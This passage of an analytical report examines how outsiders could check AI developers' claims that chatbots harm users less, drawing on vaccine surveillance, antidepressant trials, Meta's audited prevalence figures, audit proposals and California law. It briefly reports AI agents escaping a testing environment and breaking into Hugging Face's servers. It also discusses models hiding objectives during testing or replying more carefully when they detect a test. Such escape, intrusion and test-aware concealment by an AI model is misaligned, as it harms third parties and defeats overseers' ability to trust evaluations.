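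No trial compared the old and new vaccines directly. Comparing them is still informative because, for each vaccine, researchers confirmed the same diagnosis from medical records, looked at the weeks after vaccination and knew how many infants had received it. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for its successive models.

Glass and Parashar point out that documenting the remaining risk took more than seven years. A risk of 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 would have produced only about half an extra case among the 34,035 vaccinated infants in the RotaTeq trial. With more precise estimates, American officials could weigh an estimated 45 to 213 extra cases of intussusception a year against 53,000 avoided hospital stays, and they continued to recommend vaccination.

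Active surveillance for chatbots could use the same two steps, a broad search and then a reading of the records. The second step is essential. In the managed care study of RotaShield, medical records confirmed only 60% of the 67 cases that computerised diagnoses had identified. Classifiers have the same precision problem with at-risk conversations, although checking 67 records is much easier than checking millions of conversations.

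The main obstacle is that a health plan records each vaccine dose and its date, but medical records don't routinely show when or for how long a patient talked to ChatGPT. Only OpenAI has that information. If someone could link use to outcomes, even a model that lasted two months would provide plenty of data, because ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users accumulate more than 3 million person-years of use in a single day.

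### Comparing each person with himself

For their main analysis, Yih and colleagues used a self-controlled design, which includes only vaccinated infants. To see whether cases clustered soon after the dose, they compared each infant's risk period with another period in the same infant's life. They therefore did not rely mainly on comparing vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones, whose families may differ.

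If *n*₁ cases occur in a risk period of *t*₁ days and *n*₀ cases in a control period of *t*₀ days, the relative incidence is:

(*n*₁ / *t*₁) / (*n*₀ / *t*₀)

Suppose 600,000 infants receive a first dose of a vaccine. Twelve develop intussusception in the first 7 days and nine between days 22 and 42, a control period of 21 days. The relative incidence is (12/7) / (9/21) = 4. At the control period's rate, three infants would develop it in a week, so the vaccine seems to have caused nine of the twelve early cases, or 1.5 per 100,000 infants.

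This method cancels out anything constant about an infant, including sex, genes and parents' income, even if the researchers never measured it. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* points out that it also saves work, because researchers need to check vaccination dates only for infants who became ill. Murphy and colleagues also analysed their RotaShield data this way and found a relative incidence of 29.4 for days 3 to 14 after the first dose. The confidence interval for that estimate overlaps the one from their comparison with healthy infants.

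Characteristics that change over time, such as age, don't cancel out. Intussusception becomes more common during infants' first months, so a later control period has a higher background rate, and the vaccine looks safer than it is unless the researchers adjust for age. The Finnish researchers used days 22 to 42 after vaccination as the control period. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, an Indian study, used the rest of the time between the ages of 28 days and one year, and included unvaccinated cases to help adjust for age.

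With chatbots, researchers could compare a patient's weeks of heavy use with the same patient's weeks of light use. This would remove the influence of a family history of psychosis, for example, but it would not show whether the heavy use or the illness came first. A man who is becoming manic may sleep three hours a night and spend much of the rest talking to ChatGPT. His heaviest use will then come just before he is admitted to hospital, even if the chatbot had no effect on him. The vaccine researchers did not have this problem, because intussusception doesn't cause vaccination.

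It would be better to compare the weeks before and after a model update, since users don't choose its date. But when an update reaches everyone on the same day, exams, holidays or a news story about chatbot delusions could also change the number of cases that month. The design also works best when the effect of exposure wears off quickly. The risk from RotaShield returned to normal after three weeks, but a delusion that began under an old model can easily continue under a new one and lead to an admission months later.

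### Relabelling suicidal events in antidepressant trials

Vaccine researchers could confirm intussusception with an X-ray or in surgery, but no such test exists for suicidal intent. The FDA faced this problem in the early 2000s, when it examined whether antidepressants made some young people suicidal.

One of its reviewers, Mosholder, pooled trials of the drugs in young patients. He counted serious suicide-related events in 54 of 2,298 patients on a drug (2.3%) and 24 of 1,952 on a placebo (1.2%), according to The Carlat Report's *Suicide risk and antidepressants*. The newsletter calculates from this that the drugs caused one extra event per 140 patients, but it mistakenly divides the difference between the two counts by the total number of patients in both groups. The correct figure is one extra event per 89 patients treated, based on the difference of 1.1 percentage points between the two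 rates.

A larger problem was that the counts relied on the companies' labels. In trials of paroxetine, for example, GlaxoSmithKline recorded some suicidal events as "emotional lability". Other labels could make an event sound more suicidal than it was, because people also injure themselves without wanting to die.

The FDA therefore asked Columbia University to have experts reclassify the events. Posner and Oquendo describe the method in *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*. The team applied it to adverse events from 25 trials. Three experts, assigned at random from a panel of nine, rated each event under standard definitions without knowing whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo. The FDA then audited the method and found that it worked well when others used it.

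The committee in the RotaTeq trial used blinded adjudication, meaning that its members classified events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. To see why this matters, suppose that 4% of patients on a drug and 2% on a placebo have a suicidal event. If staff overlook a quarter of the events in both groups, the figures become 3% and 1.5%. The ratio is still 2, but it is based on fewer events. If they mistakenly count accidents affecting another 1% of each group, the figures become 5% and 3%, and the ratio falls to 1.7. If they overlook half of the events only among patients on the drug, both figures are 2%, and the effect disappears. Good definitions reduce all these errors, and blinding makes the last one much less likely.

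After the reclassification, FDA researchers pooled 24 trials with 4,582 patients. About 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. The relative risk was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Only one of the trials had shown a significant increase by itself. Developers could also pool small studies of chatbots, provided the studies used the same definitions and compared similar versions.

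None of the 4,582 patients in the trials died by suicide. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a rate as high as 65 per 100,000 over trials that lasted only weeks or months, which is about seven times the world's yearly suicide rate. The trials established that the drugs increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but could not show whether the drugs affected deaths. A chatbot study that counted suicidal statements could not show an effect on deaths either.

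Blinded adjudication is the easiest of these methods to transfer. Psychiatrists could read the hospital notes of patients with psychosis, with any mention of the model version removed, and decide under fixed rules whether a chatbot seems to have contributed. Blinding is harder when they judge the chatbot's replies, because models write in recognisable styles. A rater who has used both GPT-4o and GPT-5 may tell them apart within a sentence or two. Researchers can check for this by asking raters afterwards which model they thought they were reading. The blinding has failed if they guess right much more often than chance.

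Adjudication also can't recover events that nobody wrote down. Most of the antidepressant trials weren't designed to study suicidal behaviour, so the experts depended on what staff had happened to record. In 2010 the FDA recommended that all trials in psychiatric patients use an assessment that fits the Columbia categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*. Researchers now ask patients simple predefined questions during the trial instead of searching old notes.

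### Whether the warnings reduced harm

In October 2004 the FDA ordered antidepressant manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning and the publicity around it did more good than harm.

In a 2014 BMJ paper, *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues used insurance records from 11 US health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with projections from earlier trends. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% lower than projected among adolescents and 24% lower among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% higher than projected among adolescents and 34% higher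 among young adults, while suicides did not change.

The large percentage increases amounted to only about 2 extra poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and 4 per 100,000 young adults, or fewer than 80 in total among the 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults in the study.

Critics, among them Barber, Azrael and Miller, argued in the same journal that the poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts. The measure misses people who cut themselves or overdose on ordinary painkillers, and it includes some accidents. Other data on self-harm among young people showed no matching rise. The measure can also rise when only the method of attempting suicide changes. If psychiatric drugs were involved in 40% of attempts before the warnings and 49% afterwards, poisonings would rise by about 22% with no change in the number of attempts.

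The critics are more convincing about suicide attempts. Prescriptions fell abruptly and by a large amount, which is hard to explain without the warnings and the news coverage, but the evidence that attempts rose depends on a weak substitute measure. The study also had no comparison group of young people whom the warnings did not reach. It therefore can't show that the warnings increased suicide attempts, though it gives no sign that they saved lives.

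A chatbot safeguard could cause the harm Lu and colleagues feared from the warnings. If ChatGPT ended every conversation in which a user mentioned suicide, OpenAI's count of bad replies would drop sharply. Some of those users might call a friend or a crisis line, but others might turn to a less careful chatbot or tell no one.

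## Audits of company harm figures

An outside auditor could check whether a developer's count of bad replies had really dropped and whether that count measured the harm. As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an independent audit of a conversational-harm figure. The closest precedent comes from social media. In 2022, the accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures on rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram and concluded that Meta had calculated them correctly by its own criteria. But a survey of Instagram users had found that bad experiences were far more common than those figures suggested.

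### How Meta estimates prevalence

Meta has published a Community Standards Enforcement Report since May 2018. Its central figure, which the company calls prevalence, is the share of content views that showed content that broke Meta's rules. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) explains the method. Staff sample views from across each platform, and at least two reviewers decide whether the content in each view broke a rule. A third reviewer settles disagreements. Meta then divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated total, so posts count for more when more people see them.

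Human review of a sample of views measures harm better than a count of removed posts does. Meta acted on 8.2 million pieces of bullying and harassment content on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, but that number could rise because there was more bullying or because Meta got better at finding it. Human review also depends much less on a classifier's recall than OpenAI's estimates do.

The drawback is that reviewers must label a large sample. Meta reported that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.05 to 0.06% of Instagram views. If that range were a 95% confidence interval from a simple random sample, reviewers would have had to label about 845,000 views. Stratified sampling, which Meta also uses, can reduce the work. The analyst samples heavily where violations are likely and lightly elsewhere, then weights each group by its true size. A chatbot developer could use its classifier's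 scores to group conversations in this way, as long as it also sampled some that the classifier scored as harmless.

Meta publishes only an upper limit for its rarest categories. Content about suicide and self-injury made up "at most 0.05%" of views on both platforms. A change from 0.04% to 0.01%, or the reverse, would not alter that figure. Meta's figures are therefore least useful for detecting a decline in the category closest to the chatbot harms at issue.

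### What EY checked

According to *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020), Meta promised an independent audit in August 2020, chose EY in May 2021 and published the result in May 2022. EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and the internal controls behind them, which are the procedures meant to prevent and catch errors. It concluded that Meta's statements about both were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

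EY judged the calculations against criteria Meta had written. It gave no opinion on Meta's content policies, on whether reviewers had labelled content correctly, or on Meta's appendix describing its sampling and review. It also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

Because of these exclusions, the audit could miss a false decline. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of violations in one quarter and 30% in the next, perhaps because of new training or a heavier workload. Measured prevalence would fall by 22% even though users saw just as much bullying, and an audit limited to the calculation would find nothing wrong. EY also examined only one quarter, so it did not test a trend. When Meta changes a policy or method, the change affects the figures from that quarter on, so figures from different years may use different definitions.

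An audit like EY's could still assure the public that OpenAI's 65% reduction did not come from arithmetic errors, invented data or the omission of an unfavourable week. To prepare for it, OpenAI would have to write down exactly how it defines and counts a bad reply, and outsiders could criticise those definitions if it published them. But an accounting firm could also correctly certify a fall in the share of replies that fail to mention a crisis line, and this would not establish that harm had fallen, since such mentions did not save Adam Raine.

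### What Instagram users reported

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about what he saw as a gap between the company's figures and its users' experience. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that, according to the email, 51% of surveyed Instagram users had a bad experience in a typical week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content removed.

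Slides by Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, describe a survey from summer 2021 with nearly the same headline result. Researchers asked each user in a random sample about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the past week. But the list included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so 51.6% is a poor measure of abuse. The answers to specific questions are more useful, and the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta compares some of them with the published prevalence.

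| Measure on Instagram | Share |
|---|---|
| Views that showed bullying or harassment, by Meta's rules | 0.05–0.06% |
| Users who saw bullying in the past week | 28.3% |
| Users who were the target of bullying in the past week | 8.1% |
| Users aged 13 to 15 who received unwanted sexual advances in the past week | 13.0% |

The complaint alleges that the published figure misled the public, because most bullying on Instagram doesn't break Meta's rules. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since one figure is a share of views and the other a share of people. If *p* is the share of views that show bullying and a user sees *n* posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one case is:

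1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If bullying were spread evenly among users and made up 0.055% of the posts they saw, someone who saw about 600 posts a week, or 86 a day, would have a 28.3% chance of seeing at least one bullying post. Many people scroll through that many, so the different denominators, post views in one figure and users in the other, could account for the whole gap.

The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* objects to Meta's practice of reporting harm as a share of all content views. The institute's chief executive compares this to measuring Mount Everest in light-years, and proposes counting yearly views of hate speech per 100,000 people. For a user who sees 600 posts a week, a prevalence of 0.055% means about 17 instances of bullying a year, or 1.7 million per 100,000 such users. That sounds much worse than 0.055%, although both figures describe the same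 views.

Béjar has better evidence that the rules were too narrow. During his earlier period at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not violate company policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. A message such as "see you tomorrow" can be frightening, depending on who sends it. Chatbot replies are also hard to judge in isolation, because a reviewer who sees one encouraging reply may not know that it endorses a delusion the user has been building for a week.

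Meta denied that the measures conflict. In the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), its spokesman Andy Stone said that the company finds both useful and acts on both. He added that the survey covered users worldwide and didn't define unwanted advances precisely. In a statement quoted in *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress* (Ortutay, 2023), Meta said that such surveys had led to features like warnings on hurtful comments.

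Stone has a point about the survey's precision. It counted insulting or disrespecting someone as bullying, and Instagram's researchers cut their first estimate of unwanted advances among 13- to 15-year-olds from 24.4% to 13%, so surveys need auditing too. But Meta's reply doesn't address Béjar's main complaint, that executives cited prevalence in public when their own research showed much more distress.

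A user survey would help a chatbot developer measure harms that people recognise. Béjar told the Senate that teenagers know whether they have received an unwanted advance in the past seven days (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Facebook Whistleblower During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*). But a man who believes that ChatGPT has helped him break the world's encryption will not report a bad experience, and in Anthropic's data users tended to approve of the conversations that misled them. For harms like these, questions about lost sleep, quitting a job or quarrels with family would work better, and relatives could answer some of them.

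Unlike OpenAI's announcement, Instagram's survey compared ordinary users with a holdout group, from whom the company had withheld that half-year's safety changes. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about privacy. The slides don't mention a significant difference on bullying, so Meta could not have credited the changes with a fall in bullying.

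### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would go well beyond EY's. Steven Adler, who had called on OpenAI to prove its improvement, is a co-author. Auditors would use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, and would judge their practices against outside standards. The proposal explicitly covers addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Auditors could define their own metrics instead of only validating the company's choices, which would address the largest gap in EY's assessment.

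The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. Depending on the level and the scope, auditors might need to examine the model's internals, read records of its training and of company decisions, and interview staff. The examples in the last column apply the levels to chatbots and are not from the paper.

| Level | What it involves | What auditors might do to check a fall in harmful replies |
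|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information and a focus on one system | Test the old and new models, and recalculate the rates from data the company supplies |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Draw their own samples from the logs, have their own clinicians label them, and interview the staff who wrote the definitions |
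| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; not yet feasible | Confirm independently that the logs are complete and which model wrote each reply |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | Show that the company could not have altered the logs or hidden part of them |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. For a claim about harmful replies, AAL-1 would be too weak if the company chose which conversations the auditors saw. AAL-2 would be enough to catch an overly narrow definition, a badly validated classifier or a baseline that exaggerates the new model's improvement. It might miss deliberate fraud, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures show no sign of that, and honest mistakes are more likely.

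Independence is harder to secure. Meta chose its own auditor, as companies usually do, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable firm. They also call for a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and an oversight body like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

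Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain business if audits became common, which is a reason to look closely at the proposal's costs. Their interests don't affect the strength of the comparison with financial auditing, where companies routinely open confidential records to outsiders.

Timing would be a problem under any of the levels. Meta published EY's assessment 21 months after promising one and four and a half months after the quarter it covered. OpenAI may replace ChatGPT's default model in less time than that. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want audits to state the conditions under which they remain valid. An audit of the October 2025 figures could have covered the 3 October version of GPT-5 and expired when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, though it would have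 remained good evidence about October.

The existing outside checks fall short of an audit. OpenAI's clinicians belonged to its own network, the outside groups relied on Anthropic's own tool to answer their questions, and the researchers who used simulated users had no access to production traffic.

### How outsiders could check private conversations

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so a developer can't simply hand over its logs. But Béjar rejects privacy as a blanket excuse for withholding data. He testified that his team at Facebook regularly worked with outside experts, and that a company can give third parties the data they need under its existing privacy and security rules.

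The simplest arrangement is for auditors to read conversations at the developer's office and take nothing away. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. The amount of reading would be manageable. Auditors need about 24 bad replies in the earlier sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a 65% fall, according to the formula used above for Anthropic's conversations. If 2% of replies in at-risk conversations were bad to begin with, they would need 1,200 replies from each period. If only 39% of the conversations flagged by the classifier were truly at-risk, they would have to read about 3,100 flagged conversations from each period. Five clinicians who each read 50 a day would finish both periods in 25 working days.

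This would confirm that the rate had fallen but would not measure precisely by how much. It would also leave out the at-risk conversations that the classifier missed. In the earlier example, about one in 14,000 unflagged conversations was at-risk, so finding even 20 of them by random sampling would mean reading about 280,000 conversations. Auditors could reduce that number by focusing on conversations that scored just below the classifier's cutoff, or by running a second classifier of their own.

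A secure research environment would let more people work on the data for longer. Approved researchers log in to the system, run their analyses there and take out only totals that someone has checked for identifying details. Statistical agencies have used such systems for years with tax and health records. For an audit, the developer should not decide alone which results may leave. Otherwise it could block an embarrassing number on privacy grounds, and outsiders could not tell whether the concern was genuine.

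Some users would let auditors read their conversations. To estimate the rate of harm, auditors would have to recruit a random panel of users in advance instead of relying on people who volunteer after something has gone wrong. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a panel of 10,000 would include only about seven of them a week. Someone who is becoming paranoid may well also withdraw consent.

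Hardware could replace some of the trust that these arrangements require. Certain processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, which the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. If the program also fingerprints the data it reads, an auditor can confirm from the signed result that the agreed classifier ran on the agreed file, without seeing any conversations. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) bases part of its proposal for AI oversight on research into such enclaves.

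The hardware can't show that the file was complete. A developer that had removed the worst conversations beforehand would still get a valid signature. Developers could make such removal harder by publishing a fingerprint of each day's log as soon as the day ended, because any later change would produce a different fingerprint. Consenting users could help test whether the original log was complete. Suppose the developer had left out 10% of at-risk conversations, and 50 users who had been in such conversations gave auditors their own copies. The chance of finding all 50 in the log would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes the developer couldn't guess who would volunteer, and the auditors could allow for conversations that users had deleted.

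The hardware also cannot show that the classifier is accurate. An enclave would correctly run a classifier that missed half of all delusions, so clinicians would still have to read a sample of conversations.

### Whether observed behaviour is enough

Seth and Sankarapu argue that auditors can't establish some safety claims by watching what a model does. Their main example is a hidden objective. A model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so no number of good answers can prove its absence. They want auditors to examine the model's internal workings as well, but concede that the methods for doing so are immature.

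This objection mostly doesn't apply to a measured failure rate. A claim that 3% of replies in at-risk conversations affirmed a delusion last month describes text that ChatGPT has already sent, so an auditor with a fair sample of those replies can check it without knowing what happened inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate when a property, such as bias or robustness, has moderate consequences and can be broken down into parts. Conversational harm can be deadly, but people can also define and count these failures.

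Their objection is stronger against test conversations. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, and might reply more carefully to a user they detect is simulated. Auditors could check for this by comparing replies to simulated users with replies in similar production conversations. The objection also applies to predictions, because last month's rate can't guarantee that the model will behave well next year or in situations nobody has sampled.

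Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. OpenAI's claim of a 65% reduction is fragile for the first reason, because nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. An audit could fix that. If OpenAI also claimed that fewer of its users were becoming psychotic, that claim would be fragile for the second reason as well, and auditing the replies would not fix that.

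### Whether insiders can vouch for the figures

Without an audit, the public depends largely on employees to speak up if a published figure is misleading. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why their silence is weak evidence that a figure is sound.

OpenAI confirmed that month that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

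The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, but he said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them with people at other companies. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

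Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of confidential material, but it can also use confidentiality rules against people it finds inconvenient. The dispute wasn't about ChatGPT's effect on users' mental health, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's figures on that subject are wrong.

On either account, though, an employee who doubted the 65% figure would take a serious risk by showing an outsider the underlying data. If OpenAI is right, its rules forbid sharing such material without permission. If the researchers are right, even someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator may not be safe. Employees' public support for the figure is also hard to rely on, because they can't show the evidence and their employer would welcome what they say.

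Insiders can also take a long time to be heard. Béjar sent his email in October 2021 and testified before the Senate in November 2023, after investigators subpoenaed him. By then the survey results were more than two years old. An audit contract could give auditors the right to interview staff in private and bar the company from punishing anyone for their answers. An employee who doubted a figure could then say so while the model it described was still in use.

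## What laws, subpoenas and lawsuits make companies disclose

If a company doesn't volunteer for an audit, outsiders depend on what the law can make it disclose. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services, but this number can't show whether harm has declined. Investigators and the families suing OpenAI can obtain far more detailed records, but most of these will stay confidential unless someone uses them in court.

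### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to anyone who makes a "companion chatbot" available to users in the state. The law defines this as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it.

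Each year from 1 July 2027, a company must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times in the previous calendar year it referred users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. It must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from discussing them with users. The report may contain nothing else, and the office must post data from it online. The first report will cover 2026, so nobody will be able to compare two years until 2028.

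Companies must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report what they measure. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, so two companies could use different ones.

An earlier draft of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often their chatbots brought up suicide. It also required regular third-party audits. These provisions were still in the bill in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), but the enacted law has none of them. The second count would have come closest to measuring bad replies, though it would also have included cases where a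 chatbot sensibly asked a distressed user about suicidal thoughts.

### Why a count of referrals can't show a decline

The number of referrals depends on how many users are in distress and how many of them the chatbot detects. In this invented example, every detected conversation leads to one referral and there are no false alarms. The last four rows are alternative versions of the second year.

| | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Share detected | Referrals reported | Conversations missed |
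|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| More distress | 1,200,000 | 50% | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 60% | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Less distress, much better detection | 800,000 | 75% | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Worse detection | 1,000,000 | 40% | 400,000 | 600,000 |

In three of these second years, the company reports the same 20% rise in referrals, but the number of missed conversations ranges from 200,000 to 600,000. In the fourth, referrals fall by 20% only because the chatbot misses more people in crisis.

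The count also depends on how often a chatbot repeats a referral. A company that showed the hotline number after every worrying message would report many more referrals than one that showed it once per conversation. The law doesn't specify whether to count only users in California, either.

A few more figures would make the count much more useful. Clinicians could read a random sample of conversations to estimate the share of those with suicidal thoughts that the company detects. Dividing the referrals by that share would give the total number of such conversations (600,000 / 0.6 = 1,000,000 in the third row). With real data, readers would also need the precision, because false alarms trigger referrals too, and the number of users, to turn the total into a rate. To learn whether the replies had improved, they would need the failure rate under a fixed standard for each model version. The report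 is allowed to contain only the listed items, so a company would have to publish these figures elsewhere unless the legislature changed the law.

The descriptions of protocols may prove more informative than the count. If a company discloses that it replaced its detection system in June, readers will at least know not to compare referrals from before and after the change.

### Adam's Law

California has amended SB 243 once, without changing the yearly report it requires. The amending law, SB 1119, took its final form on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters' *SB 1119*, 2026). It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Another bill, SB 300, would have tightened the rules on sexually explicit material (California Senate Judiciary Committee's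 *SB 300*, 2026), but it stalled in August 2026, when the Assembly moved it to the inactive file (CalMatters' *SB 300*, 2026).

Adam's Law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies from July 2027 to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to document the results of any evaluation of each kind of harm. They don't have to publish these results. Large companies must also have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor will report on whether the company followed the law and how it tested its safeguards, but the report needn't include a failure rate in real conversations.

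The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state's attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let qualified researchers use anonymised, aggregated audit data and required a yearly public report on findings and trends. The enacted law contains neither provision. Aggregated trends would have been the most useful part for judging a decline, and would have revealed few of the trade secrets that make some confidentiality reasonable.

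### Federal and state investigations

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC used its "6(b)" authority, which allows it to study an industry without pursuing a particular violation.

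The orders asked, among other things, how the companies measure, test and monitor for negative impacts before and after release (Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025)). A full answer from OpenAI could reveal whether it tracks failure rates for teenagers over time, and since when. But the public will see that answer only if the FTC publishes it, and the agency does not appear to have issued a report. Because the inquiry focuses on young people, it may also reveal little about adults such as Allan Brooks.

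On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

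This investigation followed incidents in which AI models hacked websites, so it may not cover delusions or suicide. The request for marketing material could still matter, because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers and could ask a company to support a claim such as a 65% fall in harmful replies.

Several states also subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about the safety of ChatGPT's users, and the company promised to respond "constructively", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Curi reports that state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the FTC's demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the chatbot's safety. It isn't clear whether that suit resulted from the June subpoena.

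Subpoenas can force companies to hand over internal test results, emails and statistics that no researcher could get. Companies usually provide this material in confidence, and it becomes public mainly when officials quote it in a complaint or use it at trial. Tennessee's complaint against Meta, for example, compared Instagram's internal survey with the company's published prevalence figures. But officials choose what to quote, and they are trying to win a case, so they might quote the worst monthly failure rate and leave out the improvement that followed.

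### The coordinated lawsuits

In early 2026 a court combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. This lets one judge manage the shared questions, so the lawyers don't have to fight over the same documents in every case. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they would file more cases, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In the most recent reported step, the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

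OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment while the evidence emerges, because the cases are complex and initial filings often leave out important circumstances. It promises to start with the facts, handle private information sensitively and seek only information relevant to the allegations. It also says it will keep improving ChatGPT regardless of the litigation. The request is fair, since a complaint gives one side's account, but outsiders can judge the evidence later only if the court makes it public, and a settlement could prevent that.

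Lawsuits can reconstruct a single case in more detail than any other source, including hospital studies and harm reports. Plaintiffs can combine a complete transcript with medical records, relatives' testimony and the company's internal messages. The Raine complaint, for example, gives the number of flagged messages for particular weeks.

These lawsuits can't be used to calculate a rate, for the same reasons the Human Line Project's accounts can't. Filing deadlines and the chance of winning also affect how many families sue. OpenAI's overall failure rates would be far more useful for measuring a trend than more individual complaints. The plaintiffs could ask for those rates, and a court might order OpenAI to produce them if they bear on what the company knew.

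### How liability can discourage measurement

Raine's parents based part of their case on OpenAI's own measurements, including the 377 flags and the poor score on multi-turn self-harm tests. They could not have cited these figures if OpenAI had never scored the messages or run the tests. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise another developer not to collect such figures, or at least not to publish them.

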